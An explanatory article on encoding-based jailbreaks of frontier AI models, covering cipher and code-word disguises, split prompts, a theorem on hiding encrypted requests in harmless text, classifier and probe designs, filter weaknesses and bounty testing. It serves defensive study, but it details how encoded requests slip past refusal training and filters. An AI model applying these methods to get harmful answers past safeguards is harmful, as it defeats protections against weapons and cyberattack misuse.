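# Encoding-based jailbreaks in the testing, disclosure and release of frontier AI models

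## What is an encoding-based jailbreak, and why does it matter when a model is released?

An encoding-based jailbreak is an attempt to get a forbidden answer from an AI model by putting the request, the answer or both into a cipher or some other transformed text. The targets are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network, and add further protections to the most capable ones, called frontier models. The attack succeeds when the model can interpret the disguised text but the protections fail to detect what it contains.

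Moving every letter of "What is the capital of France?" one place along the alphabet turns it into "Xibu jt uif dbqjubm pg Gsbodf?" A capable model answers Paris to either version. An encoding-based jailbreak occurs only when a model refuses the plain version of a request but answers the encoded one, so this example doesn't qualify. A company can't simply remove the ability to read ciphers as if it were a defect, because people also give chatbots encoded text for puzzles, programming and other ordinary purposes.

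A user can disguise the request, the reply or both. In the France example, the request is in cipher and the reply is in plain English. A user could instead ask in plain English and tell the model to reply in shifted letters, which would make the answer "Qbsjt". The choice matters because protections apply at different points. A filter that reads only incoming messages can stop a plain question whatever form the answer would have taken, while a filter that reads only outgoing text receives only "Qbsjt". If both the request and the reply are in cipher, neither filter gets the content in plain English. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that some disguised answers make no sense without the request. Their remedy was a filter that reads the two together.

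### Encodings among other jailbreaks

In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as an attack in which the user tries to get around restrictions on a model's output. Some sources call this a "bypass". The restrictions are called safeguards, and they include the model's training to refuse, classifiers (separate AI systems that read prompts or answers and block harmful ones), rules about who gets access, and monitoring of how people use the model.

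One branch of the taxonomy covers text that the model can understand but that its safety training didn't address. NIST lists four kinds of disguise in this branch: encoding the data, transforming the characters, transforming the words, and transforming the whole prompt, for example by translating it into a less common language. Encoding data and transforming characters keep the wording and change only how it is written, so an attack that uses either is an encoding-based jailbreak. The wider family, obfuscation attacks, also includes altered wording, code words and requests split into harmless-looking pieces. The term "obfuscation" isn't used consistently, however. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for disguised answers and classify split-up requests separately as "reconstruction attacks", so two papers with "obfuscation" in their titles may measure different things.

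Many jailbreaks don't disguise the request, and instead use role-play or strings of text that a search program has found to disrupt the model's behavior. A reported figure for "jailbreaks" can therefore cover many encodings or none. Of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu, Wang and colleagues collected at Anthropic for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), 19 used ciphers. Most of the 28 came from experienced testers attacking safeguards in actual use, and the rest came from academic papers. This is decent evidence that skilled attackers use ciphers, but the researchers chose the collection for coverage, so it doesn't show how common ciphers are among real misusers.

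Attacks can also be static or adaptive. The letter shift above is static because it transforms every request in the same way, however the model responds, whereas an adaptive attack changes after each refusal. Either kind can use an encoding, since an attacker whose first cipher fails can try another or combine it with something else. A safeguard that stops a list of known ciphers has passed only a static test.

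### What researchers found from 2023 on

Early academic work shaped later discussion of these attacks, though the models it tested have long been superseded. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 and found that safety training did not carry over reliably to encoded text. The models could follow encoded instructions, but they often failed to refuse encoded requests that they would have refused in plain text. The paper tried encoding the request, the answer and both. Its best attacks worked on all 32 harmful requests adapted from the companies' own testing, but that figure covers several techniques in combination, so it isn't a success rate for encodings. The paper concluded that making models bigger would not solve the problem, and that safeguards have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

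The threat from encoding-based jailbreaks depends on what a model can decode. In mid-2025, that ability still seemed fairly limited. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) tested decoding on harmless passages and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on most of the easy ciphers, while every model tested struggled with the medium and hard ones. The paper attributed this to models being able to read only the schemes that appear in their training text.

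Models have since become able to read harder ciphers. In 2026, Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three Claude models and found that the most capable one decoded ciphers that the smallest could not. An encoding may therefore fail against one model only because that model can't read it, and the next model may be able to. This means a company can't assume that an old test result holds for a new release. Even when a model can read the cipher, an attack can still fail because a classifier blocks it. In the same study, some of the jailbreaks got most test prompts past Anthropic's deployed classifier, while the others got almost none past it.

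### Universal and task-specific jailbreaks

A jailbreak technique that keeps working is more serious than one that produces a single bad answer, which is mostly an embarrassment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 separates task-specific jailbreaks, which let the model complete one cyberattack task, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock most or all such tasks. Cunningham and colleagues use a slightly looser threshold for universal jailbreaks, requiring success on a majority of the target questions in a domain.

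In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that someone can use repeatedly to get harmful and accurate information. AISI is a UK government organisation, founded in 2023, whose work includes measuring how hard companies' safeguards are to evade. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Davies cares about reuse because the harmful projects that worry the institute take many exchanges with a model, and an attacker who has to invent a new trick for every step will probably get stuck.

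Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes degrees of jailbreak, from minor ones, which unblock requests that the company stops only out of caution, through narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, to universal ones. Universality differs from transferability, NIST's word for an attack's ability to work on models other than the one it was found on. A technique that unlocks everything in one company's model could still fail completely on a competitor's.

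An encoding is a natural candidate for a universal jailbreak because the same method can disguise any request. Shifting each letter along the alphabet works on any question, whereas role-play often needs a new story for each one. Zhu and colleagues could apply all 28 of their jailbreaks with templates, plus an encoding step for the ciphers, without using an AI model to tailor the attack to each question.

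It is only a candidate, though, because the wrapper has to get through on most tasks and the model has to do good work while decoding and encoding. Using the same wrapper for every request also helps the defence, because a classifier that recognises the wrapper can block everything inside it, including requests nobody thought to test. Cunningham and colleagues mention that Anthropic already trains the classifiers that screen incoming messages to block ciphers.

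### Where encodings come up in a launch

Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is a convenient example because the company described most of the steps. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic gave a small number of vetted partners access to Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology.

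A model first learns from a huge body of text, which for this one included public web pages, other datasets and material generated by other models. Further training then turns it into an assistant that behaves as the company wants. Encodings appear in both phases, but a difference between the phases makes the model vulnerable. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that large models learn common encodings in the first phase, while the examples that teach refusal contain little such unnatural-looking text.

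**Safeguards.** Companies publish safety frameworks that specify which safeguards a model needs before release, depending on what it can do. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Encodings begin to matter when a company builds these safeguards. They matter little while it is measuring dangerous capabilities, because testers can use a version of the model with the refusals removed and don't need to trick it.

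To detect cyber misuse of Fable 5, a probe (a small detector that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text) screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a classifier. Anthropic trained that classifier partly on imitations of the jailbreaks that most concerned it, which it did not name, and partly on attacks from automated systems. Developers can add encoded examples to such training data, but they may forget to.

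The next step is **red-teaming**, which means trying to break the safeguards on purpose to find the weak points before somebody else does. Company staff, contractors, members of the public competing for rewards, and governments all do this. AISI tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST in the Commerce Department and evaluates frontier models before release under agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

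Encoding is one of many tools such testers can use, but its results need an extra check. An encoded attack can fail because the safeguards held or because the model couldn't do the task. Anthropic partly addressed this by choosing cyber tasks that somewhat weaker models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards. That rules out tasks that are too hard in plain English, but the model could still fail because it can't read the cipher.

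The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the number of confirmed jailbreaks divided by the number of attempts. Confirmation is especially important with encodings because a model may misread a cipher and answer a different question. Wei and colleagues put such replies in a separate "unclear" category. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, five AI judges re-examined every apparent success, and at least four had to agree for it to count.

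A **system card** is the document a company publishes at release to report a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic issues one with each major model. Its chapter on the robustness of the cyber safeguards gives results for universal and task-specific jailbreaks but doesn't separate out encodings, so readers can't tell how much of the testing used ciphers.

Fable 5 was released to the public and Mythos 5 only to vetted partners, but the two models share the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), so only the safeguards separate what each group gets. Someone with a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have much of Mythos 5's ability to attack computer systems without being vetted. Anthropic called robustness testing essential to establishing that Fable 5 was safe enough for general availability.

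The argument applies to models that people use through a company's service. If a developer publishes the weights for download, an attacker can remove the guardrails directly, as Davies points out, and has little reason to use ciphers.

NIST recommends that evaluations continue after deployment, because new attacks appear and models change. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust, so it also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. Encoded conversations make that analysis harder, because a human or automated reviewer must decode them before judging them. But a reviewer has more time than a classifier that must decide while the user waits, and a long run of cipher text from one account may be worth investigating even before anyone has read it.

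Outsiders also find jailbreaks after release. Anthropic takes reports on Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. Under coordinated disclosure, the usual practice in computer security, the finder tells the affected company first and publishes after the company has had time to respond. This delay matters a good deal for a cipher, because anyone who reads the published description can use it to encode a different request.

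## Why can a safeguard miss a request that the model understands?

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests, but the training examples cover only a small part of the text that the model can read. Classifiers add a second check, but they have to run on every exchange, so companies usually build them from smaller models to save compute. A small model may be unable to decode a cipher that a large one reads easily. An encoded request gets a harmful answer when both protections miss it.

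### Refusal training covers less text than the model can read

Companies train models to refuse by showing them harmful requests paired with refusals. The model extends this pattern fairly well to new requests in ordinary English, but less well to requests in cipher. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the training examples, which contain little encoded text.

Refusal training may also be shallow, meaning that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply (a token is a word or a piece of one). Qi and colleagues argued this in 2024, as cited in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). If they are right, asking for a reply in cipher could weaken the protection, because an encoded reply starts with tokens that the training hardly changed, but this application to ciphers is only a guess.

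*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers, reports a more direct measurement. The researchers disguised ten questions about chemical weapons with ciphers, translations, rewordings and known jailbreaks. They discarded any prompt that didn't get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training, which should remove most cases where the model couldn't read the disguise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 14% of the attempts with refusal training alone. With classifiers added, the system blocked more than 95%. These figures combine all the disguises, so the result for ciphers alone could be better or worse.

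Companies can narrow this gap. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for its Astra model on a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the improvement to new training techniques but gives no separate figure for encodings. Training on encoded examples should help with those encodings and perhaps with similar ones, but a user can still make up a new code and explain it in the prompt.

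### A filter may be unable to decode what the model can

Filters are weaker than the models they protect mainly because of cost. Sharma and colleagues protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with improved classifiers built from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the classifiers still added 23.7% to the cost of running Sonnet. A filter as capable as the model it protects would cost much more.

In the same paper, researchers trained classifiers from models of five sizes on the same amount of data. The larger ones caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms, and among classifiers that read prompts, the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks shrank as size increased. These results support the explanation that small filters struggle with new disguises, but only weakly, because larger models are also better at many things besides decoding.

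A filter can sometimes block a message without decoding it. Letter-shifted text looks nothing like English, and a classifier can learn to block anything that looks like that. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a coded way of communicating, or that ask for an answer nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. This can catch ciphers that the classifier can't decode, but it also blocks some people with puzzles. It works only if the disguise is visible, which it isn't when the hidden request looks like an ordinary paragraph about gardening.

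### The argument that a fast filter can't catch everything

Ball and colleagues prove that such an invisible disguise is possible in principle. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that Rivest and colleagues introduced in 1996 for sending messages "to the future". The puzzle is quick to make, but solving it takes a set number of steps that must be done in order, so using more computers at once doesn't make it faster.

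In the standard puzzle, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder on division by *n*, the product of two primes, after each squaring. The answer is *r* raised to the power 2^*t*, modulo *n*. If *r* = 2, *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, which are far too small for real use, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16.

The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. They can replace the exponent 2^10, or 1,024, with its remainder when divided by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2^4 is 16, the same answer with far less work. In a real puzzle, *n* is too large for anyone else to factor, and the maker can set *t* as high as they like.

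The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a string of random bits.
2. A program that generates harmless prompts picks its words partly at random. The attacker feeds it the string in place of its random choices, and it produces a harmless-looking prompt with the string hidden in the choice of words.
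3. The model works backwards from the words to the string, does the *t* squarings, recovers the key and decrypts the request. Then it answers.

A filter that can run far fewer than *t* steps can't decrypt the request. It can't even tell this prompt from a harmless one, because the hidden string looks random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. Blocking everything that resembles a cipher wouldn't catch this prompt, because it doesn't resemble one.

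The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have good reason to believe but haven't proved. It assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. It also requires a large enough variety of harmless prompts to hide the string in them.

The biggest assumption is about the model. The theorem establishes that there is at least one model for which every fast filter fails, and the proof builds one with the decoding procedure written into it. Ball and colleagues accept that this model may be contrived, but reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have turned into real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which someone stole more than $60 million using a flaw that had seemed like a theoretical edge case. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that Claude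 or GPT could carry out the decoding procedure. Ordinary ciphers are also much easier to spot than the one in the proof.

The paper also considers much more powerful filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, or the model has a public key that the attacker can use, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can find the hidden requests. These results require a model that cooperates with the attacker, so they matter less to a company protecting a model that it trained itself. Another result covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. If a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in generated text) can survive a given kind of editing, a hidden harmful request can survive it too.

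Ball and colleagues prove that a filter can miss harmful answers even if it reads both the prompt and the answer and has more computing power than the model. The theorem applies only where the harm in an answer is itself hard to judge, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, they say, a filter on the output is trivial to build. The result therefore doesn't cover a weapon recipe in plain English, however the user disguised the question. A recipe in cipher is harder to catch, because the filter has to decide while the text is still appearing, whereas the user can take hours to decode it.

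The theorems also don't rule out filters that use the model's internals. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters can't make a model safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. The theorems only concern models built to defeat the filter, so they don't establish this for every model. The conclusion is more persuasive as an argument for looking inside the model, because a model that decodes a request must do so somewhere in its own computation, and a detector that reads this computation might not need to decode the request itself.

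### Input and output classifiers

Anthropic's 2025 system put one classifier before the model and another after it. Both learned from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, it listed acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. Sharma and colleagues used a model without refusal training to write prompts and answers for each category. They then created more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and wrapping them in jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Using more of these transformations generally made the classifiers better.

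The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the model answers. The output classifier estimates after every token of the answer whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if the estimate passes a threshold. A user may therefore see the start of a blocked answer.

The output classifier reads only the model's reply, so if the reply is in readable English, it doesn't matter how the user disguised the request. Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised replies also make sense without the prompt, such as text in base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Agreed code words are harder to catch. Attackers got models to refer to chemical ingredients as "food flavorings", and a reply written that way can look like cooking to a classifier that hasn't read the request.

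The input classifier was meant to cover this weakness by blocking prompts that set up a code. Attackers got around it by splitting up the prompt. In one example from the 2026 paper, the attacker scatters pieces of a question among harmless lines of a computer program, then tells the model to reassemble the question and answer it in an altered format. The input classifier lets the pieces through, and the output classifier has to interpret the altered format without access to the question.

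### Reading both sides together

The 2026 paper replaces this pair with an exchange classifier, which first judges the prompt alone and then checks the answer as the model writes it. The classifier reads each batch of new tokens in the context of the prompt, which makes "food flavorings" a much less convincing disguise.

Checking the model's replies also helps catch requests that are split into pieces. The model has to reassemble a scattered question to answer it, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the reassembled text often resembles the ciphers that Anthropic already trains its input classifiers to block. An attack that was hard to detect in the prompt can therefore become easier to detect once the model starts to reply. The researchers used their existing input classifier on the replies as well, so they didn't need to train a special one.

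In testing, attackers found serious weaknesses in the new arrangement about half as often per attempt as in the older pair of classifiers. But the exchange classifier used a larger model to read answers than the old output classifier did, and the new arrangement cost about 50% more to run.

### Probes and the two-stage filter

A two-stage filter saves most of that money. A cheap first stage checks everything and sends whatever looks suspicious to an expensive second stage. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm leads only to a closer look, not a refusal. For the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues first tried a small language model about a third the size of the second stage. It sent on roughly 10% of traffic but still accounted for about 77% of the filter's cost, because it had to read everything.

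They then replaced the small model with a probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results with a constant, and converts the total into a probability of harm:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights, *b* the constant, and σ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. By the paper's calculation for one openly available model, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

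Two details of the training help prevent false alarms. The probe's scores are averaged over 16 tokens, so a single odd word doesn't trigger it. The training also gives most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. Without this weighting, a probe would learn to treat a harmless opening as somewhat suspicious because some conversations that start the same way later become harmful.

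Probes are attractive against encodings because they examine a model's activations, which may contain traces of a request's meaning once the model has decoded it, even if the text is still in cipher. The paper's results are compatible with this. Probes that used every layer of the model did better than those that used only some. The probe's outputs also differed more from a text classifier's than two text classifiers' outputs differed from each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. But these results are about jailbreaks in general, so they make it reasonable to expect that probes detect encoded requests better than small text classifiers do, though they don't show this directly.

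In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal.

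Fable 5's protection against cyber misuse follows the same design. According to the system card, the decision combines the second-stage classifier's verdict with the probe's, and Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model acts by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible. Long tasks also give the filter more evidence. When Anthropic ran a standard benchmark on exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, on average after 27 turns.

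An encoded request can also arrive in a file or web page instead of the user's message. For Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, the checks apply to everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, according to Anthropic's undated help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. So moving an encoded request into an attachment doesn't by itself avoid the checks.

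### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar approach for a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in descending order of capability. Sol and Terra have activation classifiers, which do the same job as Anthropic's probes. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. The answer then resumes or stops permanently. OpenAI has to train the classifiers separately for each model, because the same content produces different activations in different models.

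All three models also have a two-stage filter for conversations. The first stage checks only whether the content is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, the content goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that OpenAI trained to compare content with a detailed list of threats. In Anthropic's design, the first stage instead checks for jailbreak attempts. A topic detector seems easy to evade with encodings, because a cipher hides the topic along with everything else. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI partly addresses this by also using activations to detect the topic. Luna has only an updated version of the older topic classifiers.

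OpenAI measured the filter on deliberately difficult examples, again without separating out encodings. In biology it caught 87.7% of harmful prompts, 89.7% of harmful answers and 94.8% overall, which suggests that checking both prompts and answers catches some cases that either check alone would miss. In cybersecurity it caught 74.9% of harmful prompts, 79.8% of harmful answers and 80.6% overall, so the gain from combining the checks was small.

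### A worked example

The following example uses invented numbers to show the weakness of a two-stage filter. The rates for harmless traffic are close to those that Cunningham and colleagues measured.

Suppose the filter checks a million exchanges and 2,000 of them are harmful, 1,800 in plain language and 200 encoded. The first stage flags 5% of the harmless exchanges, 95% of the plain harmful ones and 40% of the encoded ones. The second stage blocks 1% of the harmless exchanges that reach it and 90% of the harmful ones, encoded or not.

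| Invented example | Total | Reach second stage | Blocked | Not blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 998,000 | 49,900 | 499 | 997,501 |
| Harmful, plain | 1,800 | 1,710 | 1,539 | 261 |
| Harmful, encoded | 200 | 80 | 72 | 128 |
| All exchanges | 1,000,000 | 51,690 | 2,110 | 997,890 |

The second stage examines 51,690 exchanges, or about 5% of the total, and blocks 499 harmless ones. Those are only one in 2,000 harmless exchanges but nearly a quarter of everything blocked, because harmless traffic is much more common than harmful traffic.

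Of the 128 encoded requests that get past the filter, the second stage examined and wrongly passed only 8. The other 120 never reached it, because the first stage gave them a low score and the second stage runs only on exchanges with a high one. Even if the company replaced the second stage with a perfect classifier that could read every cipher, the filter would stop only 80 of the 200 requests. The model itself might refuse some of the remaining 120.

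The company could make the first stage more sensitive. If that stage flagged 10% of harmless exchanges and 60% of encoded harmful ones, and the second stage worked as before, the filter would block 108 encoded requests instead of 72. But it would also block 998 harmless exchanges instead of 499, and the second stage, which takes more compute, would have to process about twice as many exchanges.

In real systems, the probe keeps scoring the exchange while the model answers, so an exchange with an innocent-looking prompt can still reach the second stage partway through the reply. But in Anthropic's published design, the probe's score also counts towards the final decision, so a cipher that lowers the score without getting it below the threshold can still help the attacker at the second stage.

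### The safety margin and fallback

Companies can also make a filter stricter. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic says it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin. The company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. If a disguise makes a request look slightly less dangerous than it is, a request just over the line would get through without a margin. With a wide margin, the same disguise may only let through requests that were probably harmless anyway, while seriously harmful ones remain blocked. This works for encodings that the classifier can partly read. If a cipher makes a harmful request look completely ordinary, a wider margin won't catch it unless the company is prepared to block ordinary requests too.

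A wider safety margin makes a classifier refuse more harmless requests. An early version of Sharma and colleagues' 2025 classifiers was so strict that it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website. Their later version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by just 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology blocks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the classifier, so Anthropic doesn't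 consider the model usable for professional biology research.

A classifier can improve enough to raise fewer false alarms even with a wider margin. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model is more capable, but still got fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. However, a classifier that the company added to Fable 5 in June 2026 flagged more harmless coding requests.

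When a classifier flags a request in the Claude apps, Anthropic limits the disruption by sending the request to a less capable Opus model as a fallback and telling the user. Anthropic lists Opus 5 as the current fallback for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Developers who connect to Claude directly get a refusal by default and have to set up fallback themselves. Requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no fallback.

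Fallback makes a wide margin more tolerable, since a person with an innocent question about a virus still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Fallback is safe only to the extent that the weaker model can't do the harm the filter is meant to prevent. It may also help against encoded requests, because the weaker model may not be able to read the cipher. Opus also has its own safeguards, which can block the request.

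OpenAI made a similar trade-off with GPT-5.6. It estimates that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. When the safeguards catch a harmless request, users can easily retry it on a less capable model. OpenAI also warned that Astra's filters might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

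## How do companies and governments test for encoded requests before release?

Before releasing a model, companies attack their own safeguards and have others do the same. These tests can include encoded requests when testers use a bank of known jailbreaks, repeat attacks that worked on earlier models, run programs that search for new attacks, or try anything they like. Most published results cover jailbreaks in general, not just encodings.

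### How a cipher gets into a test

Most entries in a typical jailbreak bank are templates with a gap for the request. The tester takes a list of requests that the model should refuse, puts each one into each template and counts the harmful answers. If the template is a cipher, a short program encodes the request first. Thirty templates and 100 requests make 3,000 prompts, and the tester can send them all to the next model for comparison.

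A jailbreak bank is a static test, so a good score doesn't show how well the safeguards would handle a new cipher. Scores also depend on which jailbreaks the bank contains. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected used ciphers, but another bank could consist almost entirely of role-play.

Regression tests rerun old attacks to check that the fixes still work. OpenAI uses them to make sure that its safeguards still cover every jailbreak from its earlier rounds of testing. This is sensible for most attacks, but it misses some encodings. A cipher that an older model couldn't read never counted as a jailbreak, so the tests leave it out, even though a newer model may be able to read it. A company that wants to cover encodings should also retest the ones that failed on older models.

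An automated attacker is usually a language model that writes an attack, reads the reply and tries again. It can switch to a cipher after a refusal, or drop a cipher that the target can't read. Outside researchers also automate attacks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, for example, covers four families of automated attack on Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. Human testers are slower and cost more, but they can invent a code that nobody has used before, and their findings can go into the next bank of test prompts.

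With any of these methods, a jailbreak can look more useful than it is, because it may get past a model's safeguards but the model may then do the task badly while decoding. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a way to account for this. The company first assesses how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much worse the model performs with the jailbreak than without it. An encoding that unlocks everything but leaves the model unable to write working code would get a lower severity rating.

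### The tasks that Anthropic set for Fable 5

To test Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic wrote tasks that resemble real attacks: exploiting software flaws, developing ransomware and worms, and breaking into a target system. Some needed only a few tool calls (instructions the model gives to run a command or use another program), and others took long interactions. Anthropic wanted to know whether testers could get the model to complete these tasks, which is much harder than getting it to give one forbidden answer.

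The choice of tasks probably makes encodings look less effective than they would in a test of single questions. A cipher can hide a question completely, but it hides less of an attack on a computer, because the model has to run commands and read the output, and a classifier can read much of that too.

Anthropic defined jailbreaks broadly, including those that used custom harnesses (the software that runs a model and passes it instructions) and pipelines of several models. It expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, though not to be perfect.

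Many of the testers attacked Opus 4.8, a less capable model to which Anthropic had added very similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. The public bounty used Fable 5's classifier and a separate probe that Anthropic trained for Opus 4.8 on the same data. Most of the evidence about Fable 5 therefore comes from tests on a different model. That's reasonable for many jailbreaks but riskier for encodings, because Fable 5 may be able to read ciphers that Opus 4.8 can't.

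### The two bounties

Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran two competitions with Anthropic that paid people for successful jailbreaks. The public one used the modified Opus 4.8, and the private one used Fable 5.

Participants worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They could write the model's standing instructions, send several prompts in one attempt and use other tools, including other AI models, as long as Claude did the key intellectual work. These rules did not exclude ciphers.

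By June 5, 2026, the public bounty had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic estimates took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts produced task-specific ones. Both worked on simpler tasks that also have legitimate uses. Both also needed reframing or extra software built for the specific question, while a reusable cipher would have needed much less tailoring.

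The private bounty received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Participants found it so hard that Anthropic switched to paying them by the hour to keep them engaged.

Anthropic lists several limits on these results. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after a block. In the private bounty, identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts. The lack of automation matters a good deal for encodings, because programs are better than people at working through many variations of a code.

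A hundred thousand attempts in 1,000 hours is an average of one every 36 seconds, so many were probably small changes to earlier attempts. That would limit what can be concluded from the totals.

### What zero successes in 2,000 tries shows

Suppose that every try in the private bounty had the same chance *p* of succeeding, and that the tries were independent. The chance that all 2,000 fail is then (1 − *p*)^2000. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

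(1 − *p*)^2000 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015

So the bound is about 0.15% per try, or one success in roughly 670 tries. (A quick way to get nearly the same answer is to divide 3 by the number of tries.)

Even at a success rate of 0.15% per try, someone who makes 1,000 tries has a 78% chance of at least one success, and one is enough if the jailbreak is reusable.

The true rate could be far lower. The public bounty had two successes in 100,000 attempts, a rate of 0.002%. At that rate, the private bounty's 2,000 attempts would have produced 0.04 successes on average, so zero was the most likely result. Even at 25 times that rate, there would have been more than a one-in-three chance that all 2,000 attempts failed. The private bounty alone therefore can't show that Fable 5 is as well protected as the modified Opus.

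The calculation also assumes that submissions are independent, but real attackers rework the same idea. If, hypothetically, 20 people each made 100 submissions and each person stuck to one idea that either works or doesn't, the bounty tested only 20 independent ideas, and the upper bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14% per idea. People do change their ideas, so the right figure is somewhere between 0.15% and 14%, but nobody can work it out from the number of submissions.

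The chance of success also changes as an attacker learns, so no single value of *p* describes it. Someone who uses each refusal to work out what triggers the classifier may have almost no chance on the first try and a good chance on the 500th. After they find a universal jailbreak, most further tries succeed. Encodings make this rise in the success rate especially sharp, because a program can immediately apply a working code to the next request.

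It's more useful to know how long a skilled attacker needs to find the first jailbreak, and whether it then works on other tasks.

### The automated attacker

Anthropic's automated attacker could do some things that bounty participants couldn't. It was a version of Opus 4.7 that didn't refuse harmful requests, and it had up to 400 turns to steer the target through one of the shorter cyber tasks. When the safeguards blocked it, it could go back to an earlier point in the conversation or start again. It could also split a task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker might.

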